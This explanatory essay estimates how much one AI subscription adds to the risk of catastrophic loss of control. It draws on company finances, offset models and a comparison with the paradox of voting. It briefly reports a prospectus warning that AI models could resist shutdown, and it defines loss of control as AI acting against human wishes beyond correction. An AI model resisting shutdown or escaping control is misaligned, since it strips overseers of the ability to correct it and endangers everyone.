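# How much one AI purchase affects the risk of catastrophe

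## Why a single AI purchase seems not to matter

AI companies sell access to their models and spend much of the proceeds on computing power, both to run those models and to build more capable ones. Some researchers think later models could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction. Anyone who pays for a model therefore has some connection to that risk, however faint. Judging how faint it is, and what it gives a customer reason to do, involves what economists call a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices add up to a result that nobody wanted.

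Suppose a freelance translator is choosing between two AI models. One is better at her work or costs less. The other comes from a developer she thinks is more careful about safety, though she may be wrong about that.

She worries about *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It found that experts disagree, with some considering extinction plausible and others expecting that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at that time could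 not yet cause loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving.

Her *marginal contribution* is the difference her one purchase makes to the total risk, all else held as it would have been. In her case that means the probability of catastrophe if she subscribes to the better model, minus the probability if she subscribes to the careful developer's. The argument that she may as well ignore it runs like this:

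1. The translator gets the whole benefit of the better model, and she gets it for certain.
2. Her purchase changes the probability of a catastrophe by a tiny amount at most.
3. Everyone alive shares that change, so her own part of it is a tiny fraction of a tiny amount.
4. She therefore does better by taking the better model.
5. Every other buyer is in the same position, so they all take it, and their payments together fund the systems that create the risk.

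The buyers could all reach step 5 without being careless or badly informed, even if they all agree that the total risk is too high.

Some of the steps are weaker than they look. "For certain" slightly overstates the first premise, although a customer who pays by the month can try a model and cancel. Step 4 follows only for a buyer who considers just her own interests, since the third premise reduces only her share of the harm. The argument no longer applies if the careful developer also sells the better model, because the translator then gives up nothing by choosing it.

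### How many buyers there are

The second premise is persuasive mainly because the market is so large. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and more than 1.2 billion use it every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which cites a December 2 company briefing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, without separating individuals from businesses.

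The ChatGPT total also includes both personal subscriptions and seats that employers pay for. In February, OpenAI reported these separately, with over 50 million consumers and over nine million business users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the figures are comparable, ChatGPT gained about 140,000 paying users a day over the rest of the year, enough to offset one cancellation within a second.

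Households make up less of the AI market than the totals suggest. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) cites Bank of America Institute figures showing that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, though that was about 10% more than a year earlier. Most people use the free versions, and many who use a paid version do so at work, where someone else chose it.

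Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026, and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Customers therefore covered about 97% of the company's operating costs that quarter, which directly supports step 5. The previous quarter was different, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes a return to loss after a profitable spring.

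OpenAI's revenue is harder to pin down. Mediasat reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, puts it at $10 billion a quarter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in September who put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. Recurring revenue projects recent sales forward, and Mills's sources said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July, so the two figures need not match, but a gap this wide is still odd. On either figure, a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, supplies between three and six billionths of OpenAI's revenue.

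One purchase can be much larger than a $20-a-month subscription. Financial Express reported that about 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the preceding year, which is more than 40,000 Plus subscribers pay in a year.

### Who bears the cost

An *externality* is a harm from a purchase that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. An unusually large share of the harm from loss of control would be external. The translator and the developer would suffer too, but they are a few thousand people among about eight billion, so nearly all of the expected harm from their transaction falls on people who had no say in it.

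Researchers can't observe this for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but the harm AI has already done follows a similar pattern. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and coded each by hand for who was harmed, how they were harmed and what had gone wrong. In most incidents, the harm fell on people or institutions that had not been using the system, such as the subjects of faked pornography, companies that lost money to AI imitations of their executives, and magazines flooded with machine-written submissions. Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use the technology bear relatively little of the risk.

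That finding needs some care because the databases hold what somebody thought worth reporting, and journalists like to cover deepfakes, so most of the recorded incidents may not account for most of the harm. Harms that build up slowly, without a single triggering event, hardly appear. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite in 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, with most of the harm falling on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself.

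Many of the incidents also differ from the translator's case because one person's act clearly made a difference. Malicious use was the most common cause in the set, appearing in 198 incidents, and a fraudster who fakes an executive's voice does the damage himself. The incidents are good evidence that users can harm strangers, but they are very weak evidence about a harm to which a hundred million people each contribute a tiny part.

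Sellers face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues list among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. A company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. In many industries, courts make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, and the companies pass the expense on in their prices. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because so many parties stand between a design choice and an injury. After a large enough catastrophe, there would also be no courts to sue in. So there is little reason to think the $20 includes a charge for the risk.

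Sellers know about the risk. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces press coverage of the prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its models could resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society. Such a warning doesn't change what customers pay.

### Self-interest and efficacy

People who say that one purchase doesn't matter may mean either of two things. The *self-interest claim* is that the translator herself would bear almost none of the harm she adds. The *efficacy claim* is that she adds no harm worth counting, whoever would bear it. People often combine these claims, and some notation shows why they shouldn't.

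Let b be what the better model is worth to her over its rival, in money. Let δ be the amount by which buying it raises the probability of catastrophe, L the loss that a catastrophe would mean to one person, and N the number of people alive. If she thinks only of herself, she compares b with δL. If she gives everyone's loss the same weight as her own, she compares b with δNL. The collective action problem arises when

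δL < b < δNL

because then the purchase is worth it to her and costs the world more than she gains. The self-interest claim is the left-hand inequality. The efficacy claim denies the right-hand one: it holds that δ is zero, or so close to zero that even multiplying by eight billion doesn't rescue it.

As an invented example, suppose the better model is worth an extra $50 to her, a catastrophe would cost each person the equivalent of $10 million, and her purchase raises the probability of catastrophe by an amount δ of one in a trillion. Her own expected loss is then a thousandth of a cent, and the world's is $80,000. If δ were ten thousand times smaller, the world's expected loss would be $8, and even a perfectly impartial buyer would choose the better model. Both values of δ are tiny, so anyone who wants to know whether the purchase matters has to estimate how much risk one subscription adds.

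The self-interest claim and the efficacy claim need separate answers. If the translator cares about strangers as much as about herself, the self-interest claim doesn't apply to her, but she may still reason that the developer will train the same models on the same schedule with or without her $20. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, and it is best known from arguments about meat and carbon emissions. If she is selfish, she can accept a proof that δ is greater than zero and go on buying, since nearly all of the harm still falls on other people. A law that charged each buyer for the harm she adds would address selfishness, but a court that accepted the efficacy claim would set the charge at zero.

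*Free riding*, which means leaving others to provide a benefit that one will enjoy anyway, is a matter of self-interest. If enough customers accept a worse model to support careful developers, and the risk falls as a result, it falls for the translator too, even if she kept the better model. A free rider counts on other people's restraint to do some good, whereas someone who doubts efficacy may be willing to do her share but not see what it would achieve.

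A purchase alone doesn't show how worried a customer is about AI, which matters when asking whether people who say they are worried can be expected to buy differently. A customer who says she is worried but subscribes to the riskier product with the better model might not be very worried. Or she might be extremely worried and think her subscription is irrelevant to the risk, in which case her purchase is consistent with everything she says.

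### Buying nothing, switching, and choosing a restricted model

So far the translator has had two options, but a concerned customer can act in at least three ways, which work through different channels.

She could buy nothing. That withholds money from the whole industry, provided that she doesn't move to a free version, which can still earn money from advertising. Friar put ChatGPT's advertising business at a rate of $3 billion a year in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026); the rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, so the higher figure may not last. Spread over the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, $3 billion is less than $3 per person a year, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. Free users also consume expensive computing power, and quite possibly many of them cost OpenAI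 more than they bring in. Switching to the free version therefore withholds most of the money that leaving would.

Switching developers keeps the same money in the industry but changes who gets it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. A customer who switches to the cautious company reduces that loss by one subscription. But the cautious company is also building more capable models, and the customer's money helps it do so. Which effect is larger depends on how much the developers really differ, which a customer has little means of checking. A customer may also add a subscription instead of switching. Michigan Public interviewed one woman who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together and expects to add Claude within a year. Adding a careful developer while still paying the others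 increases the industry's revenue without reducing what any other developer receives.

The remaining option is to stay with the same developer and choose a more restricted model, or give the model less to do. The developer may receive as much money as before, so any effect on risk has to come from something other than revenue. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Revenue mainly affects capabilities. Customers can also affect opportunity by limiting what a system may do, since opportunity depends partly on the system's access to the outside world and its permission to act there.

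OpenAI's agents, called dots, show how much choice one subscription allows. According to Mediasat, a dot is always on, acts without a prompt and browses from its own computer in the cloud. With the user's permission, it can also sign in to her accounts, and in the United States it can pay for things once she confirms. A Plus subscriber who uses only the chatbot still pays $20.

A conclusion about one of these acts does not automatically apply to the others. OpenAI will never notice a missing $20, which is a reason to doubt the point of cancelling, and perhaps of switching. But that has no bearing on whether the translator should give an agent the passwords to her accounts, because there she decides what one particular system can do, whatever other customers buy.

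## Estimates of what one subscription adds to the risk

How much the translator's $20 matters depends on δ, the amount by which her purchase raises the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can observe δ, so people who try to estimate it follow the money from her payment to the risk:

1. Her payment adds to the developer's revenue.
2. Investors see the higher revenue and value the company more highly.
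3. The company raises more capital.
4. It spends the capital on building stronger systems.
5. Those systems arrive earlier, or the developer builds them with less care, and the risk rises.

Company accounts give fairly good evidence about revenue and capital, and almost none about how spending changes the risk.

### From a payment to a developer's spending

Part of a subscriber's payment covers the cost of serving her. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of about $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That is 55 cents per dollar of revenue, but it includes training new models as well as running existing ones, so serving the average customer costs less than 55 cents for each dollar she pays. A heavy user on a fixed monthly fee could still cost more than she pays.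 A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised this possibility, and another replied that OpenAI would not serve people at a loss unless it gained in some other way.

OpenAI might gain by showing investors that people will pay. A commenter on *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guessed that this matters more to a developer than the cash. If so, the translator's share of OpenAI's customers may be a better measure than her share of its revenue. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, so her share of customers is at most ten billionths, while her share of revenue is three to six billionths. Switching measures changes the answer by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

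Investors respond to financial results. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. But such a large change in a week suggests that the price rests mainly on guesses about the distant future, and one more subscriber does very little to change those guesses.

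Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in a share offering in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of that, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) also reports a $26 billion private placement with technology companies. The offering and the placement together come to about 7% of the valuation.

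It is less clear that the company spends more because it has raised more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still held $131 billion. Its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Customers have in effect paid for most of what Anthropic has done, while the investors' money has largely stayed in the bank. This weakens the argument that a subscription increases spending by raising Anthropic's valuation and helping it raise capital, and strengthens the argument that the revenue increases spending directly. It also makes it hard to believe that the company would train a smaller model for lack of $240. The cash may not last, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

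### From spending to risk

Some extra spending doesn't make models stronger, because it goes to chips used to answer customers' questions. When chips are scarce, a popular product may even leave fewer for research. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So at least one developer intends to spend a good part of its money on making its models more capable.

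Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic's prospectus also warns that AI-assisted research may advance the company's models faster than its safety work can keep up. That warning is weak evidence, because companies list risks broadly in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Amodei's claim is an informed opinion, but it concerns a delay of a year or more across the whole industry. Nobody has shown how much a given cut in spending would delay development, let alone a cut of $240.

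### A model of the cost of offsetting a subscription

In 2025, a Claude subscriber posted a numerical model of this chain on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good. The model estimates how much a buyer would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm from each dollar she spends on a subscription. It does not estimate the risk itself.

The modeller assumed that a dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a company's valuation, which was typical of startups in 2025. Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue, but the modeller attributed the difference to hopes for future products. The company is then assumed to raise and spend 5 to 20% of the added valuation, or 35 cents to $1.40. Dividing this by the $66 billion that frontier AI companies would spend in 2026 gives the buyer's share of the harm. The modeller then multiplied that share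 by the cost of offsetting the whole industry's harm. The modeller thought safety groups spent $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, so the full cost would be $300 million to $10 billion.

The mean result was $0.87 of donations per dollar of subscription, and the median was $0.06. For a $20 monthly subscription, the mean comes to about $17 a month and the median to about $1.20.

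The mean and median differ so much because the model multiplies several very uncertain numbers together. The product can be very large when they are all high but can't fall below zero when they are all low, so a few extreme cases raise the mean without changing the median. Combining $7 of valuation with the top of every other range gives only 21 cents, so the mean must come mostly from values outside those ranges, such as a much higher valuation per dollar of revenue. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), about seven outcomes in eight fall below the mean and one in twenty is above $2.70.

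Someone who wants to offset the expected harm should use the mean. But the mean depends on how likely the modeller thought the extremes were, and those guesses probably have the least evidence behind them.

Figures from 2026 show that some of the inputs are out of date. The $66 billion for industry spending was too low. The modeller assumed that about $63 billion raised by three companies would last 18 months and that those companies made up half the industry, which gives $84 billion a year. Anthropic's operating costs alone were more than $34 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $7 of valuation per dollar of revenue also looks low for a leading developer, since Anthropic's offering price valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though that is an average and the next dollar may add much less. Anthropic raised 7% of its valuation in November, which is within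 the model's range.

If industry spending is now $500 billion a year, updating to Anthropic's 2026 ratios lowers the median to about 2 cents, assuming the cost of offsetting the industry's harm has stayed the same. If that cost has grown in line with spending, the median rises to about 13 cents. Neither number deserves much confidence, because the offset cost is the weakest input and the accounts contain no evidence about it. The modeller said they had "no clue" what it was, and conceded that money alone can't make AI safe.

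Other people have picked a figure without calculating it. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* claimed that donating less than $1 to safety groups would offset paying $20 to OpenAI, but admitted giving no justification. That is under 5 cents per dollar, close to the model's median, though an unexplained guess adds little support for that estimate. The post *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* announced a plan to match two years of fees, $480, with donations to two safety organisations. Its writer had no principled reason for matching dollar for dollar, except that it is an obvious ratio for people to settle on.

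### A worked example

The price of an offset doesn't reveal δ, since a cheap donation could cancel a large harm if the charity were effective enough. A simple formula gives δ directly, for anyone willing to guess the inputs:

change in risk = P × e × s/S

P is the probability of catastrophe, s is what the translator pays in a year, and S is what the industry spends in a year. The term e is the percentage change in P for each 1% change in S.

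For example, if P is 10%, e is 0.1, s is $240 and S is $500 billion, her subscription raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 in a trillion. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, this increase amounts to 0.04 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is about $400,000 for everyone together and about 0.005 cents for her. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

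Nobody has measured e. The illustration uses 0.1 only because some number has to go there, and the result changes in proportion to it:

| e | Change in probability | Expected deaths | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 100 billion | 0.4 | $3.9 million | 0.05 cents |
| 0.1 | 5 in a trillion | 0.04 | $390,000 | 0.005 cents |
| 0.001 | 5 in 100 trillion | 0.0004 | $3,900 | 0.00005 cents |
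| 0.00001 | 5 in 10 quadrillion | 0.000004 | $39 | 0.0000005 cents |
| −0.1 | −5 in a trillion | −0.04 | −$390,000 | −0.005 cents |

Setting e to 1 divides the whole risk evenly among all the dollars the industry spends. This gives the buyer's average contribution, but her marginal contribution could be far smaller if most of the spending would happen without her. An impartial buyer who values the better model at $50 a year should still give it up unless e is below about 0.000013. For a selfish buyer, every value in the table is far too small to affect the decision.

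One way to estimate e is to guess how long a spending cut would delay dangerous systems and how much that delay would reduce the risk. Suppose that cutting industry spending by 10% would delay dangerous systems by a month, and that a year's delay would reduce the risk by a fifth. The cut would then reduce the risk by about 1.7%, making e about 0.17. If the same cut delayed them by only a day, e would be about 0.005. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two is relevant to how much a delay would help, but there seems to be no evidence on how long a delay a spending cut would cause.

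People also disagree widely about P. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of extinction risk from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Replacing 10% with 0.01% would cut the $400,000 to about $400. The plausible range for e is even wider and includes zero and negative numbers.

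The formula also treats each dollar of revenue as a dollar of spending. It assumes that nobody else buys more when the translator buys less, and that the risk rises smoothly, though it may instead jump at unknown thresholds.

If the illustration and the offset model's median of 6 cents per dollar are both right, she could cancel 0.04 expected deaths by donating $14.40, and safety charities would be saving lives for less than $400 each. Whether she donated would then matter far more than which model she bought. But that cost per life may well be too low, in which case either the harm is smaller than in the illustration or the offset costs much more than 6 cents per dollar.

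### What a planner would pay

At $10 million each, 8.2 billion lives come to $82 quadrillion, far more than humanity could ever pay. Growiec and Prettner avoid pricing each life by asking what share of the world's consumption a benevolent planner, deciding for everyone, would give up every year from then on to remove the risk of extinction from AI.

In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and there is a 10% chance that everyone dies as soon as AI takes over. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption each year to remove that chance. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year, whichever growth and discount rates they tried.

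The 87.5% sacrifice amounts to a delay of only about seven years in getting rich, because consumption growing at 30% a year rises eightfold in that time. The result depends heavily on how much extra wealth adds to well-being. The 87.5% comes from a version of the model in which well-being rises with consumption without limit. In that version, if removing the risk is impossible, the planner will accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction to get the growth. In the version that Growiec and Prettner think more realistic, well-being has a ceiling, and the planner will accept at most a 0.28% chance.

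These figures can replace the price of a life in the worked example. Growiec and Prettner's conversion to dollars implies that 87.5% of American consumption is about $16 trillion a year. With e at 0.1, the translator's subscription accounts for about 5 parts in 100 billion of the risk, and that fraction of $16 trillion is nearly $800. By this rough estimate, the planner would have Americans pay that much every year, indefinitely, to prevent one $240 subscription. With e at 0.0001, they would pay less than a dollar a year. The planner's willingness to pay measures the stakes for everyone together, so the share that depends on the translator has to be estimated separately.

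### Whether the money raises or lowers the risk

Some people who worry about loss of control think that e is negative for a careful developer, so subscribing to one makes everybody safer. According to Dubach, Amodei and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 on the thesis that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers build it, so those developers should be among the leaders, where competition over safety will push their rivals to improve. Dubach thinks the first part has held up and that the second conflicts with what the company has become. If both parts are right, customers help by keeping the careful developer among the leaders.

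A contributor to *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argued that the world spends about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a company that put similar effort into both would speed up safety proportionally far more. This test is too easy to pass, because on those figures any developer that spends more than about one dollar in 2,000 on safety increases safety work by a larger percentage than capabilities. Few critics of the industry would accept that nearly every developer is therefore making the world safer. They would say that doubling a tiny safety effort may not make up for even a small increase in the pace of AI progress. Extra revenue also may not raise safety spending if the company already funds as much safety research as it wants.

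People also disagree about how a careful developer would use the money. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei promised after the share offering that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Both could be right if Anthropic expects to become confident quickly. Customers who pay because they want Anthropic to be cautious have only Amodei's promise to rely on.

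A commenter on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* suggested that steady income from products might make even a reckless developer behave better, by making it less dependent on impatient investors. Anthropic's finances don't fit this well, because the company sought a record sum from investors even though sales covered most of its costs and it had $131 billion in hand.

For a customer who is switching, much of this dispute drops out. If she moves her $240 from developer A to developer B, the change in risk is

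P × (e_B − e_A) × s/S

where e_A and e_B are the values of e for money that goes to each developer. She reduces the risk whenever e_B is lower than e_A, even if both are positive and the careful developer is making things worse.

One LessWrong commenter scored the average AI company's effect on the future at −100 per dollar and Anthropic's at −75. By those scores, switching from an average company to Anthropic does a quarter as much good as cancelling, or about $100,000 worth in the illustration. The same commenter saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic does the most harm of any company, because its reputation for safety could make people feel secure and so prevent good regulation. In that case, switching to it would raise the risk. These scores are one person's guesses, and a buyer who knows which quantity she needs still has little evidence for estimating it.

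It is unclear whether free users, too, raise or lower the risk by leaving. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that leaving the free version saves OpenAI money on computing but may also worry its investors, and asked which effect was larger.

### Reasons to cancel other than the money

adekcz (2024), in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, argued that OpenAI had crossed a line. Staff who cared about safety had been leaving, and the company had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. The post urged other customers to cancel as well.

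Most forum objections are about the benefits and drawbacks of cancelling. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* thought that cancelling hurts the user more than the company, and advised people to use the most powerful tools they could get. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* argues that it would be bad for the world if people worried about AI went without tools that made them better at safety research and policy. That is a good argument for a safety researcher, but it doesn't apply to the translator. Another commenter proposed paying OpenAI by use, through its service for programmers, which costs far less than a subscription for typical chat. Several customers switched to Claude once they judged it about as good and had little to lose by switching.

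The case for cancelling in *Boycott OpenAI* hardly depends on revenue. Its writer doubted that lost subscriptions would influence OpenAI and hoped instead to discourage talented researchers from working there, reasoning that a few of them could determine whether it led the field or came a distant third. One commenter expected the signal from a boycott to matter far more than the withheld money, and another suggested that employees speak up when a manager is choosing a model for a whole team. None of them offered evidence on how often a public cancellation changes anyone's mind. But even without cancelling, the translator could move 50 times as much money as her own subscription by persuading one manager to switch a team of 50.

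## The comparison with voting

A voter in a large election faces a choice much like the translator's. Her vote almost certainly won't change who wins, and casting it takes time. In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs concluded that if people were rational and voted only to get the government that benefits them most, hardly anyone would vote. Yet millions of people do, which political scientists call the *paradox of voting*.

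William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned the decision into an inequality in 1968. A person votes if

pB + D > C

where:

- p is the probability that her vote is *pivotal*, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it.
- B is what she gains if her preferred candidate wins.
- C is what voting costs her, mostly in time.
- D is what she gets from the act of voting, whoever wins, such as the satisfaction of having done her duty.

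If the right result is worth $1,000 to her and p is 1 in 60 million, pB is less than two thousandths of a cent, and the trouble of even a short walk to the polling station outweighs that. D can make up the difference, but it explains little unless someone measures it separately, because a term that can take any value will fit any behaviour. Riker and Ordeshook used survey questions about civic duty to measure D. They also reported that people were more likely to vote when they expected a close result, though they later called their data weak.

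The translator's choice has the same form, except that p is replaced by δ, the change her purchase makes to the risk. B is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is what she gives up by taking the worse model.

### How likely one vote is to be pivotal

Many early estimates of p treated each voter as a coin toss. The philosopher Jason Brennan used this method for an election with 122,293,322 voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. He calculated that a vote for the candidate was worth $4.77 × 10^−2650, which is effectively zero.

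Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, showed that this number comes from treating votes as coin tosses and has little to do with real elections. If each voter's chance of supporting the candidate is exactly 50%, the same method makes a vote worth more than $1 million. The vote share from 122 million independent tosses has a standard deviation of only about 0.0045 percentage points, so an expected share of 50.5% is about 110 standard deviations from a tie. On these assumptions, an upset is about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row, but real candidates one point behind in the polls win fairly often.

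The coin-toss model fails because it assumes that the forecaster knows every voter's probability exactly. Real forecasts can miss by several points, since whatever misleads a pollster about one voter tends to mislead them about many others. A better method spreads the probability over all the shares of the vote a candidate might get. There are about N possible totals, and a tie is one of them, so

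p ≈ f/N

where f is the height of the forecast's probability curve at 50%. If the forecast centres on 51% with a standard deviation of 2 points, f is about 18. In Brennan's election, that makes p about 1 in 7 million.

Barnett found a minimum for p without choosing a forecast. Suppose there are a million other voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett assumes that when the favourite fails to win a majority, they come within ten points at least half the time. The favourite therefore has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote, a range that contains about 50,000 possible totals. He also assumes that a tie is at least as likely as any other total in that range, so its probability is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million. In general, p is at least 10u/N, where u is the underdog's chance of winning.

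The first assumption looks safe. Barnett found 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, and the favourite came within ten points of the winner in 11 of them. Under his assumptions, a vote in Brennan's example is worth at least $134.92. In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), Brennan praised Barnett's paper and noted that people now generally use statistical estimates instead of the coin-toss model.

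Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, question the assumption about ties. Suppose a candidate is polling at 52%, but the pollsters may have missed a group of voters, in which case she will get about 48%. Then she is more likely to get about 52% or about 48% than to tie. They point to the 2016 US election, when some polls included too few white voters without college degrees.

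How much this lowers p depends on how precise the forecasts are. If each of the two possible results has a standard deviation of 1 point, p is still about 5/N. If the standard deviation is half a point, p falls to about 0.03/N, but few forecasts are that precise. The objection can lower p by a factor of 30 or more in unusual cases, which is far less than the thousands of orders of magnitude in Brennan's original figure.

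Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) produced the best-known estimates in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the probability that the state would be tied in that case, because Americans elect a president state by state. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they put the average voter's chance of deciding the election at 1 in 60 million, and the chance in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado at about 1 in 10 million. The Honolulu Advertiser reported more exact figures of 1 in 6.1 million for New Mexico and 1 in 7.9 million for Virginia.

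Voters in safe states have almost no chance of deciding the election. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* cites a chance of 1 in 100 trillion for a safe state like California, based on Gelman's modelling, and treats it as zero. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) makes the same point against people who take Barnett to show that everyone should vote. In some states an upset is much less likely than 10%, and even a vote that decides a state may not decide the election.

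### What a vote is worth to everyone else

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can be rational for someone who cares about other people. As Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains, their argument depends on what happens as the population grows. The total benefit of electing the better candidate goes up, and the chance of casting the pivotal vote goes down. If the better candidate is worth g dollars on average to each of N people, and p is k/N, where k depends on how close the race is, then the expected benefit to everyone is

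p × gN = (k/N) × gN = kg

The size of the population cancels out, so a vote in a country of 300 million can do as much expected good as a vote in a town of 3,000, if the elections are equally close and matter equally to each resident. For a voter who counts only the benefit to herself, the expected benefit is kg/N, which approaches zero as the population grows.

For example, suppose the better candidate is worth $50 to each of 330 million people, or $16.5 billion in total. If a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, its expected value is $275 to the public and less than a millionth of a dollar to the voter. Barnett would halve the $275, because a pivotal vote only makes or breaks a tie, which either candidate might win. A voter who cares a tenth as much about each stranger as about herself would still value her vote at $14 to $28, which may well be worth an hour of her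 time.

The result varies enormously from state to state:

| Voter | Chance of being pivotal | Expected benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, 2008 | 1 in 6.1 million | $2,700 |
| Virginia, 2008 | 1 in 7.9 million | $2,090 |
| Average US voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $275 |
| Safe state | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.02 cents |

In a comment on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman concludes from such figures that voting is rational in high-stakes elections that people expect to be close, but not for everyone.

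The same reasoning applies to a small probability of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours supposes that the risk of nuclear war over four years is 1 in 500 under one president and 1 in 1,000 under another. It also supposes that a war would kill 80% of Americans and that each American would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it. On these assumptions, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth about $25,000 to other Americans. The vote lowers the probability of war by only 1 in 10 billion, which is still 20 times the effect of a year's AI subscription in the earlier illustration, though both calculations rest mostly on guesses.

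Population size largely cancels out for the translator too. In the earlier illustration, her $240 is about one two-billionth of the industry's spending, but about eight billion people bear the risk. If the risk is divided evenly across that spending, her share is equivalent to exposing four people to the full probability of catastrophe. Her marginal contribution could be much smaller, just as a Californian's chance of casting the deciding vote is much smaller than 1/N.

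Some people would rather ignore a chance of 1 in 60 million, however much is at stake. Barnett answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which engineers ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If there are many reactors with many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, one will soon happen. Tiny risks taken by many people add up in a similar way. If 100 million subscribers each raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 in a trillion, together they raise it by 1 in 2,000, yet the engineers' rule would ignore each subscriber's contribution.

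### Expression and duty

Perhaps most people don't vote to change the outcome. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in 1993 that people vote to express their preferences, much as fans cheer for a team. An essay from the Independent Institute compares voting with taking communion, which people do for religious reasons, not for nutrition.

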